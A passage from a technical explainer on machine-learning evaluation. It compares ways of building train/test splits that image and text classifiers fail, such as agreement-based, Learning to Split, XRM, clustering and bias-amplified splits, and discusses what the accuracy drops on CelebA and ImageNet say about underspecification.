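−log( p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ )

to its usual loss. The expression in the outer brackets is the probability that the two models give different labels, so the penalty is close to zero if they confidently disagree and large if they confidently agree. DivDis, the other method, instead pushes the two models towards statistical independence, which with balanced labels means agreeing on half the unlabelled images.

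The right amount of disagreement between the two models depends on the unlabelled images. If the first model has learned a spurious cue that is wrong on all of them, a model that always disagrees with it is always right, and D-BAT works well. If the cue is right on half of them, always disagreeing gives only 50% accuracy, and it is better to make the two models' predictions independent. Benoit and colleagues prove this for a simple two-dimensional problem. On images that join a digit and a photograph, each method's accuracy fell by up to 30 points as the unlabelled images became less like the case that suits it best.

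(There are also doubts about the penalties themselves. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* shows that some loss functions for making models disagree can reach their minimum without the disagreement reaching its maximum. It proposes a replacement that could also be used in D-BAT.)

### One training set, two architectures

To show that the architecture matters too, Benoit and colleagues built a dataset from CIFAR-10 with three labellings. One was the target task, which separated airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer from the other five classes. The other two were discovered tasks, one with a higher agreement score on an MLP and the other on ResNet-18. Both had higher scores than the target task.

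The training set contained the roughly 12,000 images on which all three labellings matched, so a network could fit it perfectly by learning any of them. The researchers then chose about 24,000 unlabelled images in two ways. In one version, the target labels were always the opposite of the labels from the MLP's preferred task, and they matched those from the ResNet's preferred task on half the images. The other version swapped the MLP and the ResNet. The researchers ran D-BAT on both versions and measured the accuracy of D-BAT's second model on further images of the same kind.

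| Target labels always opposite to | MLP | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's preferred task | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The ResNet's preferred task | 55.4% | 77.0% |

All four cases used the same training images and labels. Changing only the unlabelled images changed the MLP's score by 34 points and the ResNet's by 20, and reversed which network did better.

In the top row, the first MLP learns its preferred task, which is wrong on every unlabelled image, so the second MLP learns the target task by disagreeing with the first. The first ResNet learns a different task that is right on half of those images, so disagreeing with it everywhere is no better than guessing.

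The pattern was less clear when a vision transformer replaced the MLP. The transformer scored 76.4% on the images chosen to suit it and 68.1% on those chosen to suit the ResNet, while ResNet-18 scored 58.1% and 79.0%. Each network still beat the other on the images chosen to suit it, but the transformer scored well above chance on both sets.

This experiment is weaker evidence for the agreement-score hypothesis than it looks. Before choosing the unlabelled images, the researchers trained an MLP and a ResNet on the training set and replaced the two discovered tasks' labels on all the other images with these networks' answers. This raised the agreement scores, as intended, but it also made new networks of the same kind almost certain to follow those labels. The results show that two architectures can learn very different rules from the same labelled images, but they are not independent evidence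 that the difference in agreement scores determines which rule a network learns.

The 89.2% is also out of reach in practice, because the researchers used the true labels to select the unlabelled images.

### Disagreeing isn't enough

A network that avoids one wrong rule could still follow many others. Benoit and colleagues prove that with n test images there can be 2n − 1 labellings that each get at most half the images right, and any two of which agree on at most half. For example, if the correct labels for two images are 00, the other possible labellings are 01, 10 and 11. Each gets at most one image right, and any two agree on at most one. They extend this to larger sets with a construction from coding theory.

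Training a neural network doesn't select from all possible labellings, and the experiments show which kind it produces. The researchers set up CIFAR-10 so that a discovered task matched the target labels on every training image but on only half the unlabelled ones. They then ran D-BAT and DivDis with ResNet-18. The new models' labellings had agreement scores of 0.82 for D-BAT and 0.81 for DivDis, about the same as the target task's 0.83, but their accuracy was only 60.1% and 57.3%.

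The second model had therefore found a rule that networks learn consistently, but it was mostly the wrong one. This fits the earlier finding that a set of images has many unrelated high-agreement tasks. The MLP and the vision transformer showed the same pattern, with agreement scores between 0.85 and 0.90 and accuracy below 60%. Training five models instead of two brought no meaningful improvement on two other datasets.

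### Pretraining

Pretraining means training a network on a large dataset and then using the resulting weights, instead of random ones, as the starting point for a new task. Because pretraining changes where training starts, it is part of the learning algorithm and can change which rule the network learns.

Benoit and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset that combines pictures of birds with land or water backgrounds. In their version, every waterbird in the training set has a water background and every landbird has a land background. They report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background. The table gives results for six of the ten starting points they tried, all either random or pretrained on ImageNet.

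| Network and starting weights | Ordinary training | D-BAT, second model | DivDis, better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained with labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained with MoCo-v2 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| Transformer, random | 13.5% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Transformer, pretrained with labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
| Transformer, pretrained with MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |

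(MoCo-v2 trains a network without labels in much the same way as SimCLR. MAE trains a network to fill in hidden parts of a picture.)

Under ordinary training, some pretrained networks clearly relied on the background less than others, but none did well on birds shown against the wrong background. Worst-group accuracy was between 7.0% and 35.6% for all ten starting points, while guessing would give 50%.

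Pretraining made more difference when combined with diversification. With D-BAT, starting from ImageNet weights raised ResNet-50 from 15.0% to 67.7%, probably because ImageNet has many bird classes, which makes it easier for the second model to learn a rule based on the bird instead of the background. It was hard to predict which pretraining would work best, though. The transformer pretrained with MAE had the highest ImageNet accuracy of all the pretrained networks but did worse than the supervised ResNet-50 with both methods. The best starting point on Waterbirds was also not the best on Office-Home, a dataset of 65 kinds of household and office items in different visual styles.

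Agreement scores do not reflect these gains. In a related Waterbirds experiment, pretraining raised the worst-group accuracy of DivDis from 28.9% to 81.3%, while the agreement score of its labelling fell from 0.91 to 0.86. For D-BAT, accuracy rose from 25.3% to 59.1% and the score fell from 0.89 to 0.86. The networks used to measure the scores started from random weights in every case. The poor labellings and the much better ones were all easy for networks to learn consistently.

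### Larger pretrained models

Several studies from 2025 test models with much more pretraining than these. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) comes closest to the design of an adversarial split. Its models include CLIP, which is trained to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2, a large transformer trained on pictures without labels. One of its benchmarks, ImageNet-9, has no training images that break the link between object and background. The paper tests whether a strong model can outperform a weaker one that supplies its training labels.

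*Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) compares four pretrained models on datasets whose backgrounds mislead at test time. With one randomly chosen training picture per class, DINOv2 scored 68.1% on Spawrious, a dataset of dog breeds, while CLIP scored 46.2% and MoCo-v3 about 32%. On Waterbirds, DINOv2 had the lowest average of the four and CLIP the highest, though results varied a lot between runs. As in the work of Benoit and colleagues, no pretrained model was best everywhere. One picture per class is too little to show what these models would learn from a full training set.

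Other studies test vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, without training them on the misleading data. *SpurLens* (2025) found that all the models it tested still did worse on Waterbirds when the background was misleading. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) offers a benchmark for cues that such models have learned from ordinary web data. These studies test reliance on cues learned in pretraining, while an adversarial split tests which of two rules a network learns when both fit the new training data equally well.

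None of these four studies used splits based on agreement scores, so it's still unclear how far the accuracy of a large pretrained model would fall on one. The score might need changing first, because researchers often keep such a model's weights fixed and train only a final linear layer. This training has essentially one best solution, so two runs would agree on nearly every image whatever the labels were, as with the nearest-neighbour rule. For the score to differ between tasks, researchers would have to retrain more of the network or train each run on a different sample of images.

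## Other methods for building splits that classifiers fail

The agreement-based rule is one of several ways to build a split that lowers test accuracy. Lowering accuracy is easy, so the methods worth comparing are those where we can learn from the drop something about the network or the data.

### Hard splits that reveal nothing

The simplest hard split has almost no training data. If we train on 50 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, five per class, and test on the rest, every network will do badly, but this will show only that networks need examples.

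Splits that give classes different shares in training and test work just as well. A network trained without any ships will never predict "ship", so it scores near zero on a test set full of ships. Milder versions can arise by accident. Larson and Shah (2026), in *Splytters*, a software library for building non-random splits, tried several methods on Pascal VOC, where a model identifies the object each patch of a photograph belongs to. One method lowered the score by 52.3 points, from 75.5. However, 70% of the object patches in its test set belonged to classes that each made up less than 0.5% of the object patches in training, which Larson and Shah say explains part of the drop.

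Another method is to train a network and put its mistakes in the test set. That network then scores 0%, but only because of how the images were chosen. For example, a classifier that tosses a coin for each of 1,000 two-class images will get about 500 wrong. It scores 0% on those 500 even though they aren't especially difficult, and a second coin-tosser would get about half of them right. Real networks share many of their mistakes, so a second network would also do poorly on the first one's errors, but part of the drop would still come from selection.

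Bao and Barzilay give two more reasons not to use the errors directly. The set of errors may have the wrong size or mix of classes. It also leaves out unusual images that the network trained on. If half the polar bears on grass were in the training set, the network may have memorised them, in which case they won't appear among its mistakes.

### Learning to Split

Bao and Barzilay use a network's mistakes to train another network, which then decides the split. They call the method Learning to Split. The *Splitter* takes an image together with its label and outputs the probability of sending it to the training part. The *Predictor* is an ordinary classifier. The procedure is:

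1. Divide the images at random.
2. Train a new Predictor on the training part, setting aside a third of it to decide when to stop.
3. Run the Predictor on the test part and mark each answer right or wrong.
4. Train the Splitter to move the correctly classified test images to the training part and leave the misclassified ones where they are.
5. Apply the Splitter to the whole dataset and return to step 2, until the gap between training and test accuracy stops growing.

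The Splitter's loss in step 4 is

L = L_gap + Ω₁ + Ω₂

L_gap is the cross-entropy between the Splitter's decisions and the Predictor's right-or-wrong marks. The other two terms discourage trivial splits. Ω₁ penalises a training share that differs from 75%, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The penalty is zero at 75%, about 0.14 if the Splitter sends half the images to training, and 0.95 if it sends only a tenth. Ω₂ uses the same measure to penalise differences between the class mix in each part and that of the full dataset. Because these are penalties rather than fixed limits, the training share and class mix can move away from their targets if that makes the split hard enough.

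The Splitter's decisions are a function of the image and its label, so similar images with the same label tend to get the same decision. If the Predictor misclassifies the polar bears on grass in the test part, the Splitter will tend to move the other polar bears on grass there too, including those the Predictor had memorised, which would not appear in a list of errors. The Predictor trains from scratch each time because otherwise it might retain what it learned from images that have since moved to the test part.

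In principle, the Splitter could learn by differentiating through the Predictor's training, as task discovery does with its two inner networks. Bao and Barzilay rejected this because it would take too much computation. They also considered reinforcement learning, with the size of the gap as the reward, but in preliminary experiments the Splitter could not learn enough from a single number per split.

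### What the learned splits contain

On all six tasks that Bao and Barzilay tried, networks generalised far worse on learned splits than on random ones, although the mix of labels stayed similar. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy was 79.4% with a random split and 27.8% with a learned one.

The two image tasks were Waterbirds and detecting blond hair in CelebA, each with a known spurious cue. The Splitter had no information about these cues, but its splits were related to them. On Waterbirds, it strengthened the link between landbirds and land backgrounds in the training part and weakened it in the test part. The CelebA split was related to gender. Blond men are only 0.85% of the official training images, or about 1,400 photographs, so a network can label most men correctly by treating "male" as a sign of "not blond".

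The Waterbirds split couldn't have been perfect, because there are too few birds on the "wrong" background to fill the test part. These birds make up 5% of the official training images and half of the validation images. Bao and Barzilay combined the two sets, which gives roughly 840 such birds among 5,994 images. A test part with a quarter of the data has about 1,500 images, so it has to include hundreds of birds on their usual background.

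With two classes, the ideal Waterbirds split is also an agreement-based split, with the background as the splitting task. Birds whose background matches their type go into the training set, and the others go into the test set. Atanov and colleagues choose a splitting task before looking at the target labels, while Learning to Split finds one by repeatedly training on those labels.

Both approaches need some images that break the spurious correlation. Bao and Barzilay point out that if every polar bear in a dataset stands on snow and every samoyed on grass, Learning to Split can't detect the background cue. The agreement-based rule would also fail if background were its splitting task, because no image would qualify for the test set.

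### Mislabelled images

A network that has learned the right rule will still be marked wrong on a mislabelled photograph. The Splitter takes both the image and its label as input, so it can make the task harder by putting mislabelled images in the test set.

Bao and Barzilay tested this on the 60,000 training images of MNIST by changing some of the labels to other digits at random. When they changed 10% or 20% of the labels, the Splitter put more than 99% of the mislabelled images in the test part. When they changed 70% or 80%, there were too many mislabelled images to fit in the test part, which consisted almost entirely of them.

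This makes Learning to Split good at detecting label errors, but it also makes a low score harder to interpret. With 10% noise there are about 6,000 wrong labels. If the test part has exactly a quarter of the data and contains all 6,000, they make up 40% of it, and a network that reads every digit correctly will score 60%. Someone who saw only the score might conclude that the network had learned a shortcut, so the test images have to be checked first.

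### Using the splits in training

Bao and Barzilay mainly used their splits to train more robust networks. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) divides the training images into groups and minimises the loss on the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. Someone normally has to label the spurious cue to define these groups. On CelebA the cue is gender, and the groups are blond men, blond women, other men and other women. Bao and Barzilay replaced gender with the Splitter's decision, so one group was "blond and sent to training", another was "blond and sent to test", and so on. They also used the Splitter to divide the validation images, so choosing the final network didn't require gender labels either.

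| Training method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.7% | 64.8% | 95.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, groups from Learning to Split | 91.2% | 86.1% | 87.2% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO, groups labelled by people | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Using the learned groups gave most of the benefit of human labels, raising the worst-group score on CelebA by 42 points. Scoring still used the human-labeled groups, so this rise is also good evidence that the learned split was related to gender.

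Average accuracy on CelebA fell by 8.6 points. Blond men are so rare that even a 42-point gain on them raises the average by less than half a point, while small losses on the large groups lower it noticeably. There was no such trade-off on Waterbirds.

The procedure is also slow. It usually finishes within 50 rounds, but each round trains a new Predictor. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) reports that one run took 20 hours on Waterbirds, the smallest dataset in the paper. XRM, the method the paper proposes, took 10 minutes on the same graphics card.

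XRM trains two networks on opposite random halves of the data. Each network also labels the half it didn't train on, and when it is confidently wrong, its label often replaces the true one in the other network's training. This deliberately makes both networks rely more and more on whichever cue they learned first. At the end, XRM divides the images into those that both networks classify correctly and those that at least one gets wrong. Group DRO using this division for its groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% and an average accuracy of 91.4% on CelebA.

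Pezeshki and colleagues also ran XRM on CIFAR-10, which has no list of spurious cues. XRM put airplanes in blue skies and deer on green landscapes on the "correct" side of the split, and less typical pictures of both on the other.

Identifying the cue a network relies on doesn't show whether it should use that cue. Pezeshki and colleagues showed this with four versions of a coloured-digit dataset. Training on XRM's groups raised accuracy in the two versions where shape was the reliable cue (from 37% to 71% and from 67% to 82%) but lowered it in the two where colour was (from 75% to 40% and from 85% to 57%). Some of the versions could not be distinguished by their training data alone, so no algorithm could have determined from that data which cue was reliable.

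### Splits made from embeddings

Another family of methods takes less compute and builds splits from *embeddings* instead of a classifier's mistakes. An embedding is the list of numbers that a network computes from an image before its final layer (2,048 numbers for a ResNet-50). Similar-looking images usually have similar embeddings. In a random split, most test images have close neighbours in the training set, and embedding-based splits remove many of those neighbours.

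One method groups the embeddings into clusters and holds out whole clusters for testing. *Bridging Domain Gaps for Fine-Grained Moth Classification* (2025) does this separately for each class of moth. A class with N photographs gets √N clusters, with a minimum of five. The method adds clusters to the test set in random order until the set is large enough. Working within classes avoids the trivial split in which some classes appear only in the test set.

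Napoli and White (2024), in *Clustering-Based Validation Splits for Model Selection under Domain Shift*, look for the split that makes the two parts as different as possible. They measure the difference by the distance between the average embedding of each part (after a transformation that lets averages capture more than position, and which the simplest version omits). For parts T and V of a set S with n images,

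distance² = n / (|T| · |V|) × (spread of S − spread of T − spread of V)

where |T| and |V| are the numbers of images in each part, and the spread of a set is the sum of squared distances from its own average. The spread of S is fixed, and so are the sizes. Pushing the two averages apart is therefore the same as making each part as compact as possible, which is what clustering algorithms do.

For example, if four images have the one-dimensional embeddings 0, 1, 9 and 10, the spread of the full set (the sum of squared distances from the mean) is 82. Splitting them into {0, 1} and {9, 10} gives each part a spread of 0.5, so the squared distance between the two averages is 82 − 1 = 81, and the distance is 9. Splitting them into {0, 10} and {1, 9} gives spreads of 50 and 32, so the distance is zero.

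Napoli and White add the condition that each class must be divided in the same proportion. They use the held-out part as validation data to choose between networks that will be used on data from a new source. Across five image datasets and one of whale recordings, networks chosen this way averaged 77.7% accuracy on the new source, compared with 74.7% for those chosen with a random validation set and 80.1% for those chosen with labelled data from the new source itself. A hard split can therefore be useful for choosing a network, even when the score on the split is not of interest.

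Other methods aim mainly to keep near-copies from appearing on both sides of the split. In *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026) worked with frames from drone videos, where neighbouring frames are almost identical. They linked images with very similar embeddings and kept each linked group on one side of the split, which removed 98.5% of the near-duplicates between training and validation images.

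If a dataset records which object each photograph shows, it can be split by object without using an embedding. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) puts all photographs of the same piece of rubbish on the same side of the split. Three pretrained networks scored 100% on a random split (macro-F1, an average over classes that counts both missed items and false alarms) and lost only 1.2 to 2.1 points on unseen objects. Two networks trained from scratch lost 15.4 and 18.7 points. One of them was 1.8 points behind its pretrained version on the random split and 18.4 points behind on unseen objects.

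The most demanding splits separate whole categories of objects. In *Not All Splits Are Equal*, Fircă, Bărbălau and colleagues (2025) tested whether a classifier can learn an attribute from some objects and recognize it in unrelated ones, for example by learning "has four legs" from dogs and applying it to chairs. They trained linear classifiers on embeddings from four pretrained models and scored each classifier by how far it beat chance. With CLIP, the score was 43.6 on a random split, 38.6 when they held out clusters, and 33.2 when they held out whole categories such as "container".

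The clusters came from the embeddings of a single model, Swin-V2, which also had the largest drop, 8.9 points compared with 5.0 to 5.7 for the others. A split may work best against the model that supplied the embeddings, or Swin-V2 may just be worse at this kind of generalisation. It also had the largest drop on the category split, which was based on people's labels.

### Bias-amplified splits

Embedding-based splits become much harder when they also use the labels. *Fighting Bias with Bias* (Reif and Schwartz, 2023) introduced such a method for text. The method clusters the examples and labels each one *biased* if it has the most common label in its cluster, and *anti-biased* otherwise. The network is trained only on biased examples and tested only on anti-biased ones.

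In an image dataset, a cluster might contain 80 ships and 20 airplanes, all against blue backgrounds. The ships would go into the training set and the airplanes into the test set. With two classes, this is the agreement-based rule with "the most common label in this image's cluster" as the splitting task, so the accuracy identity holds here too. On QQP, where the task is to say whether two questions are duplicates, the large language model RoBERTa scored 31.3%, so it must have given the cluster's most common label on the other 68.7% of the test examples.

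Reif and Schwartz also test a model trained on all the training data, to measure how much of such a drop comes from the training set and how much from choosing difficult test examples. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI (MNLI). The middle row uses a test set chosen another way, by collecting the examples that were hard for a smaller model to learn.

| Test examples | Trained on everything | Trained on biased examples only |
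|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 90.4% | 88.4% |
| Hard for a smaller model | 59.9% | 51.7% |
| Anti-biased, from clusters | 71.9% | 50.5% |

For the examples that a smaller model found hard, selection accounts for 30.5 points of the fall in accuracy and the training set for only 8.2, which shows the problem with collecting a model's mistakes. For the cluster method, selection accounts for 18.5 points and the training set for 21.4. Training on a random set of the same size as the biased one made no difference, so the additional drop from the biased set isn't due to having fewer examples.

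Putting 20% of the anti-biased examples back into training recovered about half of the lost accuracy, but even with 70% restored, the model was still less accurate than one trained on all the data. Two methods for reducing bias, applied without restoring any examples, raised the MultiNLI score by less than one point.

The anti-biased examples made up only 13% to 21% of the original test sets, which Reif and Schwartz consider too few for datasets whose test sets are already small. Larson and Shah address this with a variant called minority-grow, which starts with the anti-biased examples and adds their nearest neighbours until the test set reaches a chosen size.

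### Thirty-one methods compared

Until recently, most of these methods existed only in code written for a single paper. The library by Larson and Shah gives 31 of them the same interface, which takes embeddings (and labels, for some methods) and returns a list of training and test images. Some methods make the test set harder, while others make it easier or match the training and test sets as closely as possible.

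The image experiments used three pretrained networks (CLIP, DINOv2 and a ResNet-50) to embed each picture, and trained only a linear classifier on top. Each split put 70% of the images in training. The table gives the drop in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) compared with a random split.

| Test set consists of | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
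| *Random images (accuracy)* | *92.8%* | *70.9%* | *87.0%* | *92.3%* |
| Anti-biased images and their neighbours | 25.2 | 24.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 |
| One side of a cut through the weakest links between similar images | 16.9 | 27.2 | 22.6 | 15.6 |
| Isolated images | 12.7 | 24.2 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Images far from the average | 12.1 | 23.0 | 18.0 | 11.3 |
| Images near a classifier's decision boundary | 12.1 | 17.4 | 14.3 | 9.2 |
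| Outliers | 10.2 | 18.1 | 14.1 | 8.2 |
| Whole clusters | 8.9 | 13.9 | 17.0 | 8.8 |
| The part that maximises the distance between averages | 0.5 | 13.8 | 1.7 | 11.3 |

The bias-amplified variant was hardest on three of the four datasets, but its results depend heavily on the number of clusters. When Larson and Shah varied this number from 5 to 200, the drop changed by a median of 15.9 points across their image, text and audio datasets.

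These CIFAR-10 drops are smaller than the 37 points that Atanov and colleagues measured with ten classes, but the results aren't directly comparable. Atanov and colleagues trained whole networks from random weights on half the images, while Larson and Shah trained linear classifiers on top of large pretrained networks.

They trained complete networks on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned document pages in 16 classes. A ResNet-50 scored 90.6% on a random split. Holding out the pages farthest from the average lowered this by 19.9 points, and holding out whole clusters lowered it by 24.3. LayoutLMv3, which also reads the text on the page, scored 94.9% on the random split and dropped by 11.9 and 14.9 points on the other two, respectively. The splits were made with CLIP's embeddings, so an embedding-based split can be hard for networks that weren't used to make it. Across three runs of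 the cluster split with each network, the drop ranged from 22.6 to 25.5 points for the ResNet-50 and from 14.0 to 16.2 for LayoutLMv3. The other results come from single runs.

### Different doesn't always mean harder

Most embedding-based methods assume that a network will do worse on images unlike those it trained on. Larson and Shah found an exception in SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They trained a classifier to distinguish the training examples from the test examples in one split, and it reached an AUC of 0.995. (AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random test example a higher "test" score than a random training example, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Yet accuracy at labelling the reviews didn't fall. The method had mostly separated short sentences from long ones, with averages of 7.2 and 15.3 words, and the sentiment classifier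 classified both about equally well.

A huge difference between training and test images may not matter if the labels don't depend on it, but even a modest one matters a great deal if it breaks a cue that networks can use. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) examines a set of children's chest X-rays with an official test set. Its training and test images are fairly hard to tell apart (AUC 0.697). Within the training images, properties of the image files alone predict the diagnosis almost perfectly, but this shortcut fails on the test set.

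### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | Tied to one learning algorithm? | Cost | What a drop suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement-based, discovered task | Target labels and a search for tasks | Yes, the one used in the search | About 24 hours on CIFAR-10 | The network prefers another rule that fits the training data |
| Agreement-based, random-network task | Target labels and an untrained network | Partly | One pass through the images | The same |
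| Learning to Split | Target labels and repeated training | Yes, the Predictor's | 20 hours on Waterbirds | The training images support a rule that fails on the others, or the labels are wrong |
| Clusters, outliers or distant images | An embedding, and labels to balance the classes | No, but it depends on the embedding | One pass, then clustering | The network does badly on unfamiliar images |
| Bias-amplified | An embedding and target labels | No, but it depends on the embedding | One pass, then clustering (after training a model, in the original method) | The network gives an image the label that its lookalikes usually have |

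The methods should also differ in where they put mislabelled images. Learning to Split gathers them in the test set. A bias-amplified split probably does too, since a ship labelled "airplane" will usually sit in a cluster of correctly labelled ships and count as anti-biased. A cluster or outlier split that ignores the labels should have no such tendency. The agreement-based rule should put about half of the mislabelled images on each side, provided the splitting task is unrelated to the errors and divides the images evenly.

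The same method can also produce different splits with different embeddings. With 31 methods available, someone could easily pick a split that makes a rival's model look bad or their own look good. Larson and Shah recommend always reporting the random-split score as well, along with the method, its settings and the random seeds.

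## What the drops say about accuracy on CelebA and ImageNet

The CelebA result suggests a three-step argument against taking benchmark accuracy at face value:

1. With the same photographs, labels and learning algorithm, accuracy on blond hair is 94% with one split and 42% with another.
2. Accuracy therefore belongs to the combination of learning algorithm, training images and test images, not to the model alone.
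3. A high score on a random split therefore doesn't show that a network learned the intended feature, which here is hair colour.

The ImageNet figures of 59% and 29% fit the same argument. The first two steps of that argument are sound, with some qualifications, but the third doesn't follow from them without further support.

### Two scores from two networks

Each split has its own training set, so the 94% and 42% accuracies come from different networks. The 42% therefore doesn't measure how the network that scored 94% would do on harder photographs.

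The network that scores 94% on its random test set would score at least about 88% on the adversarial test photographs. The adversarial split uses half the data for testing, so about half the images in any random test set are also adversarial test images. Even if all the network's errors, 6% of the random test set, fell on that half, it would be wrong on about 12% of those images.

Harder test photographs can therefore account for at most 6 of the 52 points, which leaves at least 46 that must come from the choice of training photographs. By the accuracy identity, a network trained on a random half follows the splitting task on at most 12% of these photographs, compared with 58% for networks trained on the adversarial half.

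The same calculation doesn't help with ImageNet, because a network with 59% accuracy overall could be right on as few as 18% of the adversarial test images. But the ImageNet rule makes it unlikely that these images are much harder than the rest. If dark pictures tended to get splitting label 1 and were hard to classify, they would go to the test set for one group of classes and to the training set for the other. Unless someone grouped the classes by difficulty, most of the 30-point drop must come from the training images here too.

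The second step is close to a truism, since a network's accuracy depends on what it trained on. But the effect is surprisingly large for two training sets of about the same size and class balance.

The third step of the argument has a gap. A network trained on a random half of CelebA mostly doesn't learn the splitting task, because the task's labels disagree with the real labels on about half of its training images. Ordinary training data prevents the failure that the adversarial split creates, so that failure isn't evidence that ordinary CelebA classifiers learned the wrong feature.

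Suppose someone has only the adversarial training half and splits it at random. Hair colour and splitting label match on every photograph, so a network can classify them all correctly by following either. Its random-split score would presumably be high, and the owner could not tell from it that such networks get 42% on the other half. Bao and Barzilay report a similar gap on MNLI, where a language model scored 93.6% on the training side of a learned split and 27.8% on the test side.

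Any dataset could be the easy half of a larger one that nobody has collected. A random-split score of 94% means the network doesn't rely entirely on a cue that is right for only 80% of the test images. It could still rely on a cue that is right for 94% or more, or on a mixture of cues.

### Did the network make a mistake?

One objection is that the network isn't at fault. A person who saw only the adversarial training half, without knowing what the labels meant, couldn't tell which rule was intended either.

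This is correct, and it means the fault lies in how people train and test the network rather than in the network itself. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source. If those models follow different rules, nothing in the procedure favours the model people want.

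They distinguish this from structural failures, in which the unwanted cue improves the score. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they judge cancerous. The marks may reflect information that isn't in the photograph, so a classifier that ignores them will score lower on such data. Gender in CelebA is arguably a structural cue too. When the hair is hard to see, knowing that the person is a man makes "not blond" a better guess. In an adversarial split, by contrast, a network could ignore the cue and still fit the training half perfectly.

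To look for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random choices. They also trained 30 copies of a larger network on ImageNet after pretraining it on JFT-300M. They tested all the networks on artificially degraded ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average and standard deviation of each group's accuracy.

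| Test images | ResNet-50 | Larger pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 copies score almost the same on the ImageNet validation set. On pixelated pictures, the spread between their scores is 24 times as large, and a copy's ImageNet score is a poor predictor of how well it will do.

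D'Amour and colleagues treat this spread as the sign of underspecification, since a structural failure should affect every copy in the same way. Adversarial splits show that underspecification can occur without a large spread. The CelebA training half doesn't determine which of the two rules to learn, yet accuracy varies by only 2 points, because the learning algorithm's biases lead to much the same result each time. Someone who retrained the network 50 times and looked for differences could easily miss the underspecification.

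Ordinary ImageNet training also produces consistent mistakes. Two of the ResNet-50s gave the same answer on 49.1% of the ObjectNet images. Each was right on only 25.9%, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 23%, even with a thousand classes to choose from.

### Would such a split ever occur in practice?

It's hard to imagine a change in the world that would reverse the relation between hair colour and an untrained network's output, so the 42% is not a forecast of how well a face classifier will do in practice.

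Milder changes do happen, for example when a clinic buys a new camera. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The copies' scores varied more on these images than on the standard test set, and the difference was too large to be explained by the smaller number of images (287 compared with 3,712).

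Complete reversals mostly happen when researchers create them on purpose. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial cues to medical data. When a cue predicted the label extremely well in training and the relationship reversed at test time, ordinarily trained models did worse than chance, as on CelebA. Methods designed to resist such cues improved results significantly only in these extreme cases, and even then fell well short of a model never given the cue.

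An adversarial split is also a poor way to check a particular trained classifier, because it requires training a new network, and the result therefore describes the learning algorithm. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which keep the trained network and change the test images, so the result applies to that network.

### Small networks and wrong labels

Halving the training data affected both kinds of split alike. A more serious objection is that the networks in the CelebA and ImageNet experiments were small by current standards and had no pretraining, which can change which of two rules a network learns. The larger network in the table above was far more accurate on degraded images than ResNet-50, but its copies still differed. This is a reason to expect some effect in bigger models, though it does not measure that effect directly.

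One learning algorithm that scores well on a random split but badly on an adversarial one is enough to show that a high random-split score doesn't guarantee that a classifier has learned the intended rule. But showing how today's classifiers behave would require new measurements on them.

Wrong labels could also lower a score, and Learning to Split tends to collect them in its test set. On CelebA, however, random labelling errors could explain at most about 6 points of the 52-point drop. A network can't predict such errors, so it couldn't score 94% on a random split if more than about 6% of the labels were randomly wrong. If all these errors landed in the adversarial test half, they would make up 12% of it, and a perfect network would score 88%. The agreement-based rule should instead divide them about evenly between the two halves.

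Systematic labelling errors are different because a network can learn them. If CelebA's labellers often marked grey hair as blond, a network that did the same would be scored as correct on a random split. This wouldn't cause a drop, but "94% correct" would then mean agreement with the labellers rather than with people's actual hair colour.

ImageNet's main label problem is that many pictures show more than one thing. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) describes ImageNet-ReaL, a new set of annotations that corrects errors and allows several labels per image. These annotations cover only the validation images, so they can't be used to rescore the split from Atanov and colleagues, who tested on half of the training images. But a network that names the wrong object in a crowded picture is marked wrong on both kinds of split, so this problem should lower both scores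 more than it widens the gap between them.

### Three claims about the official score

A drop in accuracy on an adversarial split implies that the official score measures something narrower than readers assume. It doesn't imply that the score is miscalculated or that near-duplicates inflate it.

The official scores still estimate average accuracy on images like those in the official test sets, and nothing in the experiments suggests they were miscalculated.

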